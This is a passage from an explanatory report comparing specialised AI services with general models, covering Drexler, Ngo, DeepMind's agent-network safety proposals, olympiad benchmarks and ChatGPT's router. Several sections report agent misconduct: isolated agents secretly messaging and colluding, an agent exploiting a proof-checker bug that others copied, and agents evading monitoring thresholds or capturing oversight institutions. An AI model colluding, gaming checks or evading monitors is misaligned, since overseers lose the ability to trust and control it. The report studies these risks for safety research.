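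Ngo also thought, with less confidence, that safety researchers should still concentrate on unified agents. He expected a system of services to be less likely to cause a catastrophe, so there would be less risk to remove. For example, cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5.

### Whether one model is cheaper or better

Language models have since supported Ngo's argument about shared abilities. A single model can now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler later acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide such services. But Gato's Atari results suggested that joint training may not help with every pair of tasks.

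Drexler returned to the question in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), where he made an economic case for specialists. The computation needed to train a model, C, is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on, D. To get the best result from a given budget, developers increase D in step with N. Therefore

C ∝ N × D and D ∝ N, so C ∝ N²

Training a model with a tenth as many parameters costs about a hundredth as much. The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore pay for 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together, the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters as the large one, and each would cost a tenth or a hundredth as much to run. Drexler noted that mixture-of-experts designs reduce computation by a constant factor but do not change how it grows with model size.

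The calculation is sound, but it leaves out the supply of data. By the same formula, each 50-billion-parameter model trains on a tenth as many tokens as the large one, so 100 of them use ten times as many in total. If they all train on the same general text, much of their extra capacity will store the same knowledge 100 times, which was Ngo's point about shared abilities. If they train on different text, developers must find ten times as much of it, and that much may not exist for some specialities. Developers can avoid part of this problem by fine-tuning, which means training an existing general model further on specialised data, but someone must first pay to train the general model.

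Drexler had his own explanation for why specialist models had achieved only limited results so far. A good cardiology model needs cardiologists to choose its data and check its answers, but most of them work in hospitals and universities and have little experience of training models. AI companies have concentrated on abilities that their own staff can use and judge, especially programming. They found it easier to train ever larger general models than to organise experts in hundreds of fields. Drexler expected this obstacle to shrink as AI assistants helped experts build models themselves.

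Drexler's 2019 forecast did not need a general model, but in his 2025 essay, large general models interpret requests, keep track of the context and delegate work, while smaller models supply depth in particular fields. He described generality as a speciality of its own. He kept his claim that many components would share the work, but conceded that a broadly capable model might have to direct them.

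Drexler's main example was Biomni, a biomedical research system that a group at Stanford University had just presented. In Biomni, a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Some of the packages contain language models, vision models or other trained networks, and an AI agent helped the developers assemble the collection. He thought Biomni showed that a group of specialists could combine products from even narrower fields into a system far more capable than any of its parts.

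Biomni is good evidence that developers can combine services, but not that a collection of AI specialists can replace a general model. It is an orchestrator, in the sense used earlier, with a very large set of tools. A single language model selects which components to use, and the 59 databases store information but do not reason about it. The list of components also does not show how much each one contributes, which would require a comparison on the same tasks.

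Drexler's premise about automated development has some support. He cited NovelSeek, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in which several agents develop training methods and network designs for particular scientific tasks. His broader claim, that the industry was already reorganising itself around orchestration, had weaker support. The details came from a summary written by Anthropic's Claude, which Drexler said he had not checked and told readers not to cite as fact.

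### Whether a combined system becomes an agent

Ngo thought that even if services came first, commercial pressure would turn them into something like a single agent. Suppose one AI gives a company strategic advice and another carries it out, both better than the chief executive could. The company has little reason to keep the chief executive involved, and the owners may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

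Ngo also worried about the component that coordinates the other services. Unlike a translator, which can stop after each document, an overseer that assigns services to unfamiliar tasks needs a broad understanding of the world and may have to follow a complicated plan for months. If it has a goal of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of limited services too, and that they would then disagree about whether it could compete with a single model trained for the whole job.

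The systems built since then support Ngo's view of what the overseer would be. Biomni uses a general language model as the overseer, and Drexler recommended the same arrangement in his 2025 essay. He also came to think that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected, and that companies would probably build them even though services had made such agents less valuable.

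But a general model in charge of other components is not yet the agent with open-ended goals that Ngo described. If a biologist asks such a system to analyse one set of genes, it can finish the analysis and stop. The same components would be much closer to Ngo's agent if their owner let them run for months, removed the approval steps and told them to maximise the laboratory's discoveries. Combining services therefore makes such an agent easier to assemble.

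### General intelligence in a network of agents

Drexler's idea reappeared in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), who cite his report as a precedent. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. They argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork AGI", a group of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills and tools.

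Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of AI agents that can do financial analysis although no single member can. To produce a financial report, Agent A, an orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A writes up the results.

A patchwork AGI would extend this arrangement across a large network. An agent given a task could pass it to the most skilled agent available, divide it further or buy a missing skill from another agent. Agents from different developers need common ways to communicate, so Tomašev and colleagues emphasise shared standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol. They also expect cost to favour a network, because a leading model is too expensive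 for most tasks and a cheaper specialist is often good enough.

General ability could build up slowly in such a network, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. The network might not need a central orchestrator. It could also include people, and Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired them for narrow or physical jobs but set the objectives itself. They think companies could adopt agents slowly if agents are costly to install, and very rapidly if common standards make installation easy.

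The financial example is weaker than it looks. If all four agents run on the same model, they may differ only in their instructions and tools, and one agent with search, document and coding tools could write the same report. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that shares an author with this one, describes specialisation in current groups of agents as often superficial. Many of these agents are copies of a general model with different prompts, and they often gain efficiency by working in parallel rather than by having different skills.

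Single models have also improved. Tomašev and colleagues supported their case partly by noting that most models could not complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than about three hours. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated this limit at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. As single models become able to do more of these tasks, a network adds less. The cost argument is more durable, because a cheap specialist may still be the sensible choice for a task that an expensive general model could do.

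### Safeguards for the network

Tomašev and colleagues propose putting agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and real financial systems, with monitored connections to the outside. They describe four layers of protection and acknowledge the weaknesses of each.

| Layer | Example of a safeguard | Difficulty that Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Automatic limits that slow or stop trading between agents when activity rises suddenly | Each connection that makes the market useful is also a possible way out |
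| Safety of each agent | Tests of resistance to manipulation, and a reliable way to stop the agent | Strict containment of a single agent may be impossible |
| Monitoring | A search for groups of agents that become a stable, highly capable core | Agents may learn to stay just below any fixed threshold |
| Regulation | Legal liability and insurance for harm that a group causes | Powerful people, or the network itself, could take control of the central institutions |

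One of the market rules would require an agent to pay a deposit into an account it does not control before it accepts a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer confirms that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the injured party or an insurance pool. This gives the agent a financial reason to behave well even when its owner is not watching. But the overseer may make mistakes or be manipulated, so it needs safeguards and tests of its own.

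Tomašev and colleagues also want to charge agents for harm to shared resources. An agent that fills a common database with repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Under their proposal, the database would compare each new entry with its existing entries. An agent whose text was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, while one that added new, verifiable information would pay little. They acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful, so each database would need its own way of estimating an entry's value.

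The four layers work best if they fail for different reasons, which may be hard to achieve if many agents run on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues count shared models as an advantage for coordination, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies may share a weakness, and a message that manipulates one trading agent could then manipulate thousands of others, including the AI overseers. Tomašev and colleagues present their framework as a research programme and acknowledge that many of its measures are not yet fully developed.

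### Collectives as one route to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues address a later stage. They use "AGI" for a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, a lower standard than that of Tomašev and colleagues. They require artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually every field. As a rough minimum, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time.

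They base these informal definitions on a mathematical measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both authors of the paper, published in 2007. It scores an agent π by its average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every such task μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate the score exactly. The score depends only on performance, like the scales of generality described earlier. Genewein and colleagues likewise allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances.

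They describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could all advance at the same time:

- Developers could continue to increase computing power, data and the size of models.
- Researchers could replace the current methods with fundamentally different ones.
- Many AGI agents could organise themselves, or be organised by people, into a more capable collective.
- AI systems could speed up AI research, and each generation could help to build the next.

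The third route could work even if individual models stopped improving. Developers could use more computing power to run more copies of a model, which could divide a large problem among themselves. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others at once. An AI in charge of a company could talk directly to every worker, which would make a very large organisation easier to run from the centre. Agents might instead coordinate through prices and auctions, as people do in markets.

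Both Google DeepMind papers are closer to Ngo than to Drexler on agency. They draw on work by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a group such as a company can be an agent in its own right. A fully automated company could therefore have beliefs and aims that none of its member agents has. The papers accept Drexler's view that general ability may come from many parts, but not his hope that such a system would avoid becoming an agent.

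Genewein and colleagues also describe a cycle that resembles Drexler's premise about automated development. Specialists do a job with fewer resources, the collective uses the savings to add agents, and the larger collective can support narrower specialities. Human societies have developed partly in this way. Genewein and colleagues do not know whether the cycle will matter much for AI, since most current agents are not truly specialised.

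They also do not know which kinds of problem a group of agents can solve better than its members can alone, or whether running more copies is a better use of computing power than building a larger model. Coordination might require so much work that extra agents add little. They hope experiments will reveal "multi-agent scaling laws" that would predict how a group's ability grows with its size. Of the four routes, only the first has enough historical data for such predictions.

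Google DeepMind researchers wrote both papers, but neither paper announces a system, describes how Google builds Gemini or commits the company to building collectives of agents. Tomašev and colleagues are most concerned about a network that nobody designed, with agents that belong to many different owners.

### Testing a model or testing the whole system

Developers usually test a model by giving it tasks and examining what it does, but these tests can miss dangers that arise only when models work together. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. One agent compiles a list of employees, another writes a polite email about a software update, and a third builds a login page. Each request looks ordinary, and a model that would refuse the whole plan may accept any one part of it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a paper on economies of AI agents,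 identifies the same gap between verifying each agent and ensuring that the whole system is safe.

A model's test results can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. A developer may test an orchestrator with five tools, and a customer may later connect it to fifty. Drexler warned in *Orchestrating Intelligence* that an orchestrator with few dangerous abilities of its own could still direct enormous resources. He thought regulators should treat such a system as a changing collection of capabilities rather than a fixed product.

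Groups of agents can also find ways to cooperate that their developers did not intend. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages and acted together. Drexler's 2019 report had argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. But he assumed, among other things, that the systems would have different abilities and roles and that critics would keep no memory of earlier exchanges. Many copies of one model that can communicate would not meet those conditions.

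A combined system also has an advantage for safety, because people can inspect its parts and the messages between them. An orchestrator that delegates a task has to send instructions, which a monitor can record, search or block. If a single model plans the task internally, researchers see only some of its reasoning and cannot be sure that part is accurate. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that a network of agents could be easier to govern than one opaque AGI.

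This is a good argument for a system that one company runs and records in full. It is weaker for the open network that worries Tomašev and colleagues, where no single owner may have all the records and the volume of messages could overwhelm human reviewers. Monitors also need to know that a channel exists before they can read it. Drexler himself expects models to exchange lists of numbers from their internal layers instead of written text, which would be more efficient but would mean that people could no longer simply read the messages.

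One experiment shows both the danger and the possible benefit of many agents. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread, and other agents used it on their own unsolved problems. Testing one of those agents alone might never have revealed the cheating.

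Some of the agents pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the conference organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. Genewein and colleagues add that such AI referees would need reliable protection against collusion and against persuasion by the agents they police.

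## General models overtake some purpose-built systems, 2023 to 2026

Drexler expected specialised services to handle most jobs even after general models arrived. Since 2023, researchers have checked this in a few fields by giving a specialised system and a general model the same or nearly the same test. General models caught up fastest where both questions and answers are text.

### Medicine and finance

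Google made Med-PaLM 2 in 2023 by training its general language model PaLM 2 further on medical questions. Med-PaLM 2 answered 86.5% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams. GPT-4, with no extra medical training, had scored about 81%. Later that year Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%, above Med-PaLM 2's, by changing only the prompts. Their software found similar practice questions with worked answers, asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, repeated each question with the answer options reordered, and took the most common answer.

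Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on roughly equal parts financial documents and general text. On ConvFinQA, a set of questions about the figures in company reports, it scored 43%, while GPT-4 scored about 76% without worked examples in its prompt. BloombergGPT was still better at identifying the names of companies and people in financial documents. BloombergGPT had 50 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was probably much larger, though OpenAI has never published its size. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a financial model of GPT-4's size would have beaten it.

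### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, and students must prove their answers.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two specialised systems that attempted the 2024 problems. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. To train it, Google DeepMind first fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement. Its language model trained on each result that Lean confirmed, which improved later searches, much as in AlphaZero. AlphaProof kept training during the contest,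 on variations of the contest problems that it generated itself.

A mistranslated problem did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving the wrong statement. In the contest, it would have lost all seven points on a mistranslated problem, which may be why people translated the six problems by hand.

AlphaGeometry 2 combined a Gemini-based language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts about a diagram by fixed rules. The hard step in a geometry proof is often adding a point or line that the problem does not mention. In Problem 4, which asked for a proof that two angles add up to 180 degrees, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E that formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, from which the proof followed. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving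 the formal version.

The two systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. One solution took minutes and others took up to three days.

A year later, Google DeepMind used a general model. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, enough for gold. Deep Think, which replaced AlphaProof's search through formal steps, explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them before it answers.

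The 2025 model was still partly specialised. Luong and Lockhart disclose that Google DeepMind gave it extra reinforcement learning on problem solving and theorem proving, access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and general tips on IMO problems. Publicly available models did much worse, scoring below 40% on the same contest according to *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang and Yang closed that gap in 2025 without extra training, reaching gold level with publicly available models and software that had the models repeatedly check and revise their proofs.

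Grading matters more for proofs in ordinary language, because no program can certify them as Lean does for formal proofs. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers had marked the 2024 solutions. Luong and Lockhart described the 2025 solutions as officially graded by IMO coordinators, the people who mark the students' work. *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate solutions on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes and discussions with team leaders and other coordinators. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best".

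This is a fair criticism of the procedure, but the IMO confirmed that the solutions Google DeepMind submitted were complete and correct. It did not inspect the system that produced them. OpenAI stayed outside the official process and had three former medallists grade solutions from an experimental model, as The Sizzle reported. That model also scored 35, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that it had solved the same five problems as Gemini.

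*IMO 2025* also objects that the problems change so much from year to year that comparing AI models precisely across contests is practically impossible. A rise from 28 to 35 points means solving one more problem, and a different set of six problems could easily have produced that difference. The change in method is more significant, since Gemini needed neither human translators nor days of computation.

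### The 2026 Olympiad

At the July 2026 contest in Shanghai, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Huawei used a system called Celia, and the social media company RedNote used a language model called dots-note-3.0. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. RedNote said that the rules banned human help and that the organisers graded the results. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) adds that dots-note-3.0, which solved all six problems, was the lightest of three models in its family.

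| Year | System | Time | Score | Gold threshold | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Up to three days for a problem | 28 | 29 | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | Contest limit | 35 | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | Contest limit | 35 | 35 | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | Celia; dots-note-3.0 | Set limit | 42 each | 29 | IMO organisers |
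| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | Contest limit | 30 | 29 | IMO graders |

Other perfect scores from 2026 have weaker support. *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that the investor Deedy Das tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI and announced that each had scored 42 points. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those solutions.

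The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful unofficial test. It covered five models, each in several harnesses, including the provider's own coding agent and a harness called AutoFyn. A complete proof earned seven points, and anything less earned zero. A different company's model or another leading model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both Anthropic's own coding agent and AutoFyn, so it did not need AutoFyn or software built for mathematics. Weaker models still benefited from a better harness. GLM 5.2, for example, averaged 20.7 points in its provider's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. None of the weaker models solved Problem 3 in either harness.

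General models now also write formal proofs, AlphaProof's speciality. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes software that guides a model through separate sessions of solving, reviewing and verifying. Using this workflow, both GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Kimi K3 solved all six 2026 problems, starting from Lean translations by Axiom Math. On Lean-Eval, a harder set of 304 formal problems, the workflow raised the number that GPT-5.6 solved from 112 to 251. Lean still checks the proofs, as it did in 2024, but the model that writes them no longer has to be a dedicated prover. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it was continuing to develop AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry.

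### Programming contests: o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI made a more direct comparison in programming by testing two systems on the same problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) starts with o1, a general model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI then built a specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The contest has six problems, each divided into subtasks that earn separate points, and allows 50 submissions per problem.

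OpenAI trained o1-ioi further on difficult programming problems and surrounded it with a strategy that people had designed for the contest:

1. The software split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each one.
2. The model also wrote programs that generated random test inputs and others that checked whether those inputs obeyed the rules of the problem. The software kept 256 inputs that passed at least 75% of the checks.
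3. It ran every candidate program on these inputs and grouped the ones that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups using test results and a learned estimate of quality, then submitted the best programs, beginning with the hardest subtask.

Grouping helps because correct programs for the same subtask should produce the same output for every valid input, even if their code looks different. Without grouping, the software might use many of the 50 submissions on programs with the same mistake.

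The later model o3 received the whole problem in a single prompt. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

| System | Submissions per problem | How the software chose them | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-designed strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 |
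| o3 | 50 | Most computation | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. Under the contest rules, o1-ioi finished near the middle of the human field, while o3 would have won gold. o1-ioi's score under the relaxed limit shows that it could already write many good programs but could not reliably identify them.

Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show the separate effects of training and strategy. The original o1 had a rating of 1,673. o1-ioi, which had extra training on programming, reached 1,807 without its hand-designed strategy and 2,214 with the full strategy. The strategy therefore added about three times as many points as the specialised training. An early version of o3, the next general model, reached 2,724 without the strategy, a larger gain over o1 than the training and strategy produced together.

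Through reinforcement learning, o3 learned to do for itself part of what the o1-ioi software did with its test inputs. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was correct, o3 often wrote a second program that slowly tried every possibility, and compared the two on small inputs.

But o3 and o1-ioi differed in several ways besides the strategy. OpenAI trained o3 with significantly more computing power than o1, and the version that tried the IOI problems had newer training data. OpenAI also ran that test after the contest, whereas o1-ioi had competed live. The paper supports the claim that o3 could win gold without the o1-ioi strategy, but it gives no score for o3 with that strategy, so readers can't tell whether the strategy would have helped.

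Later work suggests that such strategies remain useful for some models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought back large-scale sampling, grouping by behaviour and ranking. With their software, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems.

Google also extended Deep Think to programming. Breuer (2025), in *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, reports that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved a problem that no university team solved. Google reached gold level in both mathematics and programming within two months using the same family of models, although it may have trained the two contest versions differently.

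### The effect of specialised training on models of the same size

In each of these comparisons, the general model was also newer, had more training, or was probably larger. Experiments by the chip company NVIDIA come closer to isolating the effect of specialisation, because they compare a general model with specialised versions of itself.

For the 2026 IMO, Moshkov and colleagues started from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters. They trained one specialist on about 415,000 examples of writing, correcting and grading proofs, and another by reinforcement learning on proof problems. They then tested the general model and both specialists on 30 problems, including 20 that had not been published before, for a total of 210 points. Each model wrote 128 proofs per problem, judged them, and revised the most promising ones for up to eight rounds.

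After one round, the proofs that the general version had accepted were worth 34 points, compared with 70 for the version trained on examples and 47 for the reinforcement learning version. After eight rounds, the totals were 145, 147 and 152 respectively. Adding the best remaining proof for each unsolved problem raised the final scores to 162, 165 and 180. The extra computation used for revisions almost eliminated the lead of the version trained on examples, which had begun with twice the general version's score. The reinforcement learning version finished 18 points ahead of the general version.

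A jury of three models from other companies set these scores, so small differences are uncertain. For the real contest, the same jury gave NVIDIA's solutions about two points more than the official graders did, because it gave too much credit to incomplete proofs of Problems 3 and 6.

Pooling attempts from both specialists after one round led to 159 points, while spending almost the same amount of computation on the reinforcement learning version alone led to 139. Adding the general version's first attempts solved no further problems, but NVIDIA kept that version in its contest system because its proofs gave the later rounds more variety. The combined system scored 30 points at the IMO, one above the gold threshold.

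NVIDIA's programming experiments suggest that specialised training helps small models most. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes training a small Nemotron model, which uses three billion parameters at a time, on competitive programming. With one solution per problem, its average score on the 2025 IOI rose from 130 to 291. The general Nemotron 3 Ultra, which uses 55 billion parameters at a time, scored about 273, and similar but shorter training raised that only to 304.

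Both specialists still scored below several general models, including GLM 5.2, which scored about 396. NVIDIA had trained them on worked solutions written by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using 1.2 million solutions for the small model alone. DeepSeek scored about 332 on the same test. The small model scored well below DeepSeek on the 2025 IOI but slightly above it on LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of programming problems, with 71.6% against 69.5%.

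Ficek and colleagues then built a version of Ultra specifically for the 2026 IOI. In a test that the organisers did not supervise, it scored 535.4 under the contest's time and submission limits. The best human score was 498.27. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* later reported a perfect 600 on the same problems for GPT-5.6 Sol in its general workflow. The two systems used different software and amounts of computation, so the extra 65 points cannot be credited to GPT-5.6 alone.

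### Scientific models that stay separate

Google keeps its main scientific models apart from Gemini. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, takes a list of molecules, such as a protein and a possible drug, and predicts the position of every atom when the molecules bind. It starts from random positions and corrects them in many small steps. AlphaGenome, released in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, including how active each gene will be in different tissues. A biologist can estimate what a mutation does by changing one letter and comparing the predictions before and after the change.

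Google's weather models work with numbers for temperature, wind and pressure around the globe. GraphCast, from 2023, was trained on about four decades of records. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as the newest observation and repeats the step to forecast ten days ahead. Successors such as GenCast produce many possible forecasts from one starting point so that forecasters can estimate the chance of a storm.

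Google could convert weather data into tokens and train Gemini on it, as DeepMind did with robot movements in Gato. The benefit is doubtful, because training on millions of novels probably teaches a model very little about wind speeds over the Atlantic. A specialised network can also be designed to suit the problem. GraphCast, for example, passes information between neighbouring points on a globe, and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of Google's chips.

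General models are more likely to take over the work around these systems. Gemini could read a biologist's question, call AlphaFold through a tool and explain the result, while AlphaFold still made the prediction.

### Tuned variants and the Codex models

Developers also continue to release specialised variants of general models. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, for computer security, alongside the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company might release such a variant because it performs better, or because it lets the company give approved security teams abilities that it blocks for everyone else.

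A variant may also be temporary. From September 2025 OpenAI released versions of its GPT-5 models tuned for programming, reusing the name Codex from its 2021 programming model. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was still separate from the main line. In March OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which it described as the first main-line reasoning model to include GPT-5.3-Codex's programming abilities.

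OpenAI did not explain how it had combined the Codex model with its general model. It could have added the Codex training data to the general model's training, or trained the general model on the Codex model's outputs. Codex remained the name of OpenAI's coding agent, whose harness could now run on the general model.

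## ChatGPT's automatic choice of model, 2025 to 2026

In early 2025, ChatGPT users had to choose between OpenAI's GPT models, which answered at once, and its o-series models, which reasoned at length first. From August 2025, a router made that choice. A year later, OpenAI gave most subscribers a single model for both quick answers and long reasoning, and soon afterwards it stopped choosing for them. This is the best documented case of a large developer using a router to choose among its own models, because OpenAI described the design in a system card and recorded most of the later changes in its release notes.

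### The crowded menu of early 2025

During 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, o1 and o1 pro mode. In January 2025 it added o3-mini and o3-mini-high, a version of o3-mini that used more reasoning effort (Thurrott, 2025). Users could tell little from the names about which model to choose for an everyday task, such as getting advice on a tax form.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on 12 February 2025, "We hate the model picker as much as you do." He said OpenAI wanted to unify its GPT and o-series models by creating systems that "know when to think for a long time or not", and he described GPT-5 as "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3" (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He could have meant either one trained model or several models under common software.

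The number of models in ChatGPT's menu grew before it shrank. Altman had said that OpenAI would no longer ship o3 as a separate model, but the company released it separately in spring 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also show that the company added GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to ChatGPT in May 2025 and o3-pro in June.

### The design of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as several models with a router to choose between them. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, gpt-5-main, for most questions and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. The router chose according to the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Each model also had a mini version, which took over when a user reached a usage limit.

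The choice could make a considerable difference to the answer. OpenAI tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without access to the web:

| Model | Role in ChatGPT | Model it succeeded | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Most questions | GPT-4o | 46% | 47% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Harder questions | o3 | 55% | 40% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Harder questions after a usage limit | o4-mini | 22% | 26% |

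The mini model got far fewer questions right, but it also gave fewer wrong answers than either of the larger models because it declined to answer about half the questions. ChatGPT searches the web by default, which probably narrows these gaps in ordinary use.

OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. If a user reads a quick answer and then selects the reasoning model, the router can learn to send similar questions straight to the reasoning model. These signals can be misleading. People who don't know that a second model exists will never switch to it, and some may prefer a fast, confident answer to a slower, more accurate one. Correctness is easy to measure for a sum but hard for advice about a job offer. OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave each signal or how often the router chose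 badly.

The router was part of ChatGPT. Developers who used the API accessed the reasoning models directly and chose a size themselves. GPT-5 pro, offered on the most expensive plans, was gpt-5-thinking with a setting that ran more computation in parallel, so it did not add another set of weights.

OpenAI presented the arrangement as temporary. The system card and the launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), both state that the company planned to integrate the capabilities into a single model "in the near future".

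### How a router trades quality against cost

OpenAI has not published the router's decision rule, but a simple formula shows the problem that any such router has to solve. For a request x, it picks the model m with the highest value of

Q(m, x) − λ · C(m)

Here Q is the expected quality of that model's answer, C is the cost of the computation that produces it, and λ is the amount of quality the company will give up to reduce C by one unit. C can also include the user's waiting time.

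Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, a fast answer costs one unit, a reasoning answer costs ten, and λ is 0.02. For a question about the capital of Australia, the fast model might have an expected quality of 0.98 and the reasoning model 0.99. After subtracting λ times the cost, the router compares 0.96 with 0.79 and picks the fast model. For a comparison of two mortgages, the expected qualities might be 0.55 and 0.85, so the router compares 0.53 with 0.65 and picks the reasoning model.

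If the company doubles λ to 0.04 because it is short of computing power, the values for the mortgage question become 0.51 and 0.45, so the question now goes to the fast model. Neither the models nor the router's quality estimates have changed, but the user gets a worse answer and has no way to find out why.

The same illustrative costs show how expensive a router can be. If a share p of all messages goes to the reasoning model, the mean cost of a message is

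(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p

When p rises from 1% to 7%, the mean cost rises by about half, from 1.09 to 1.63 units. A further rise to 24% would nearly double it, to 3.16 units.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that, shortly after GPT-5 launched, Altman said the use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the cheaper of OpenAI's two main paid plans at the time. The Decoder does not specify whether he was counting people or messages, but his post on X referred to the percentage of users who used a reasoning model each day.

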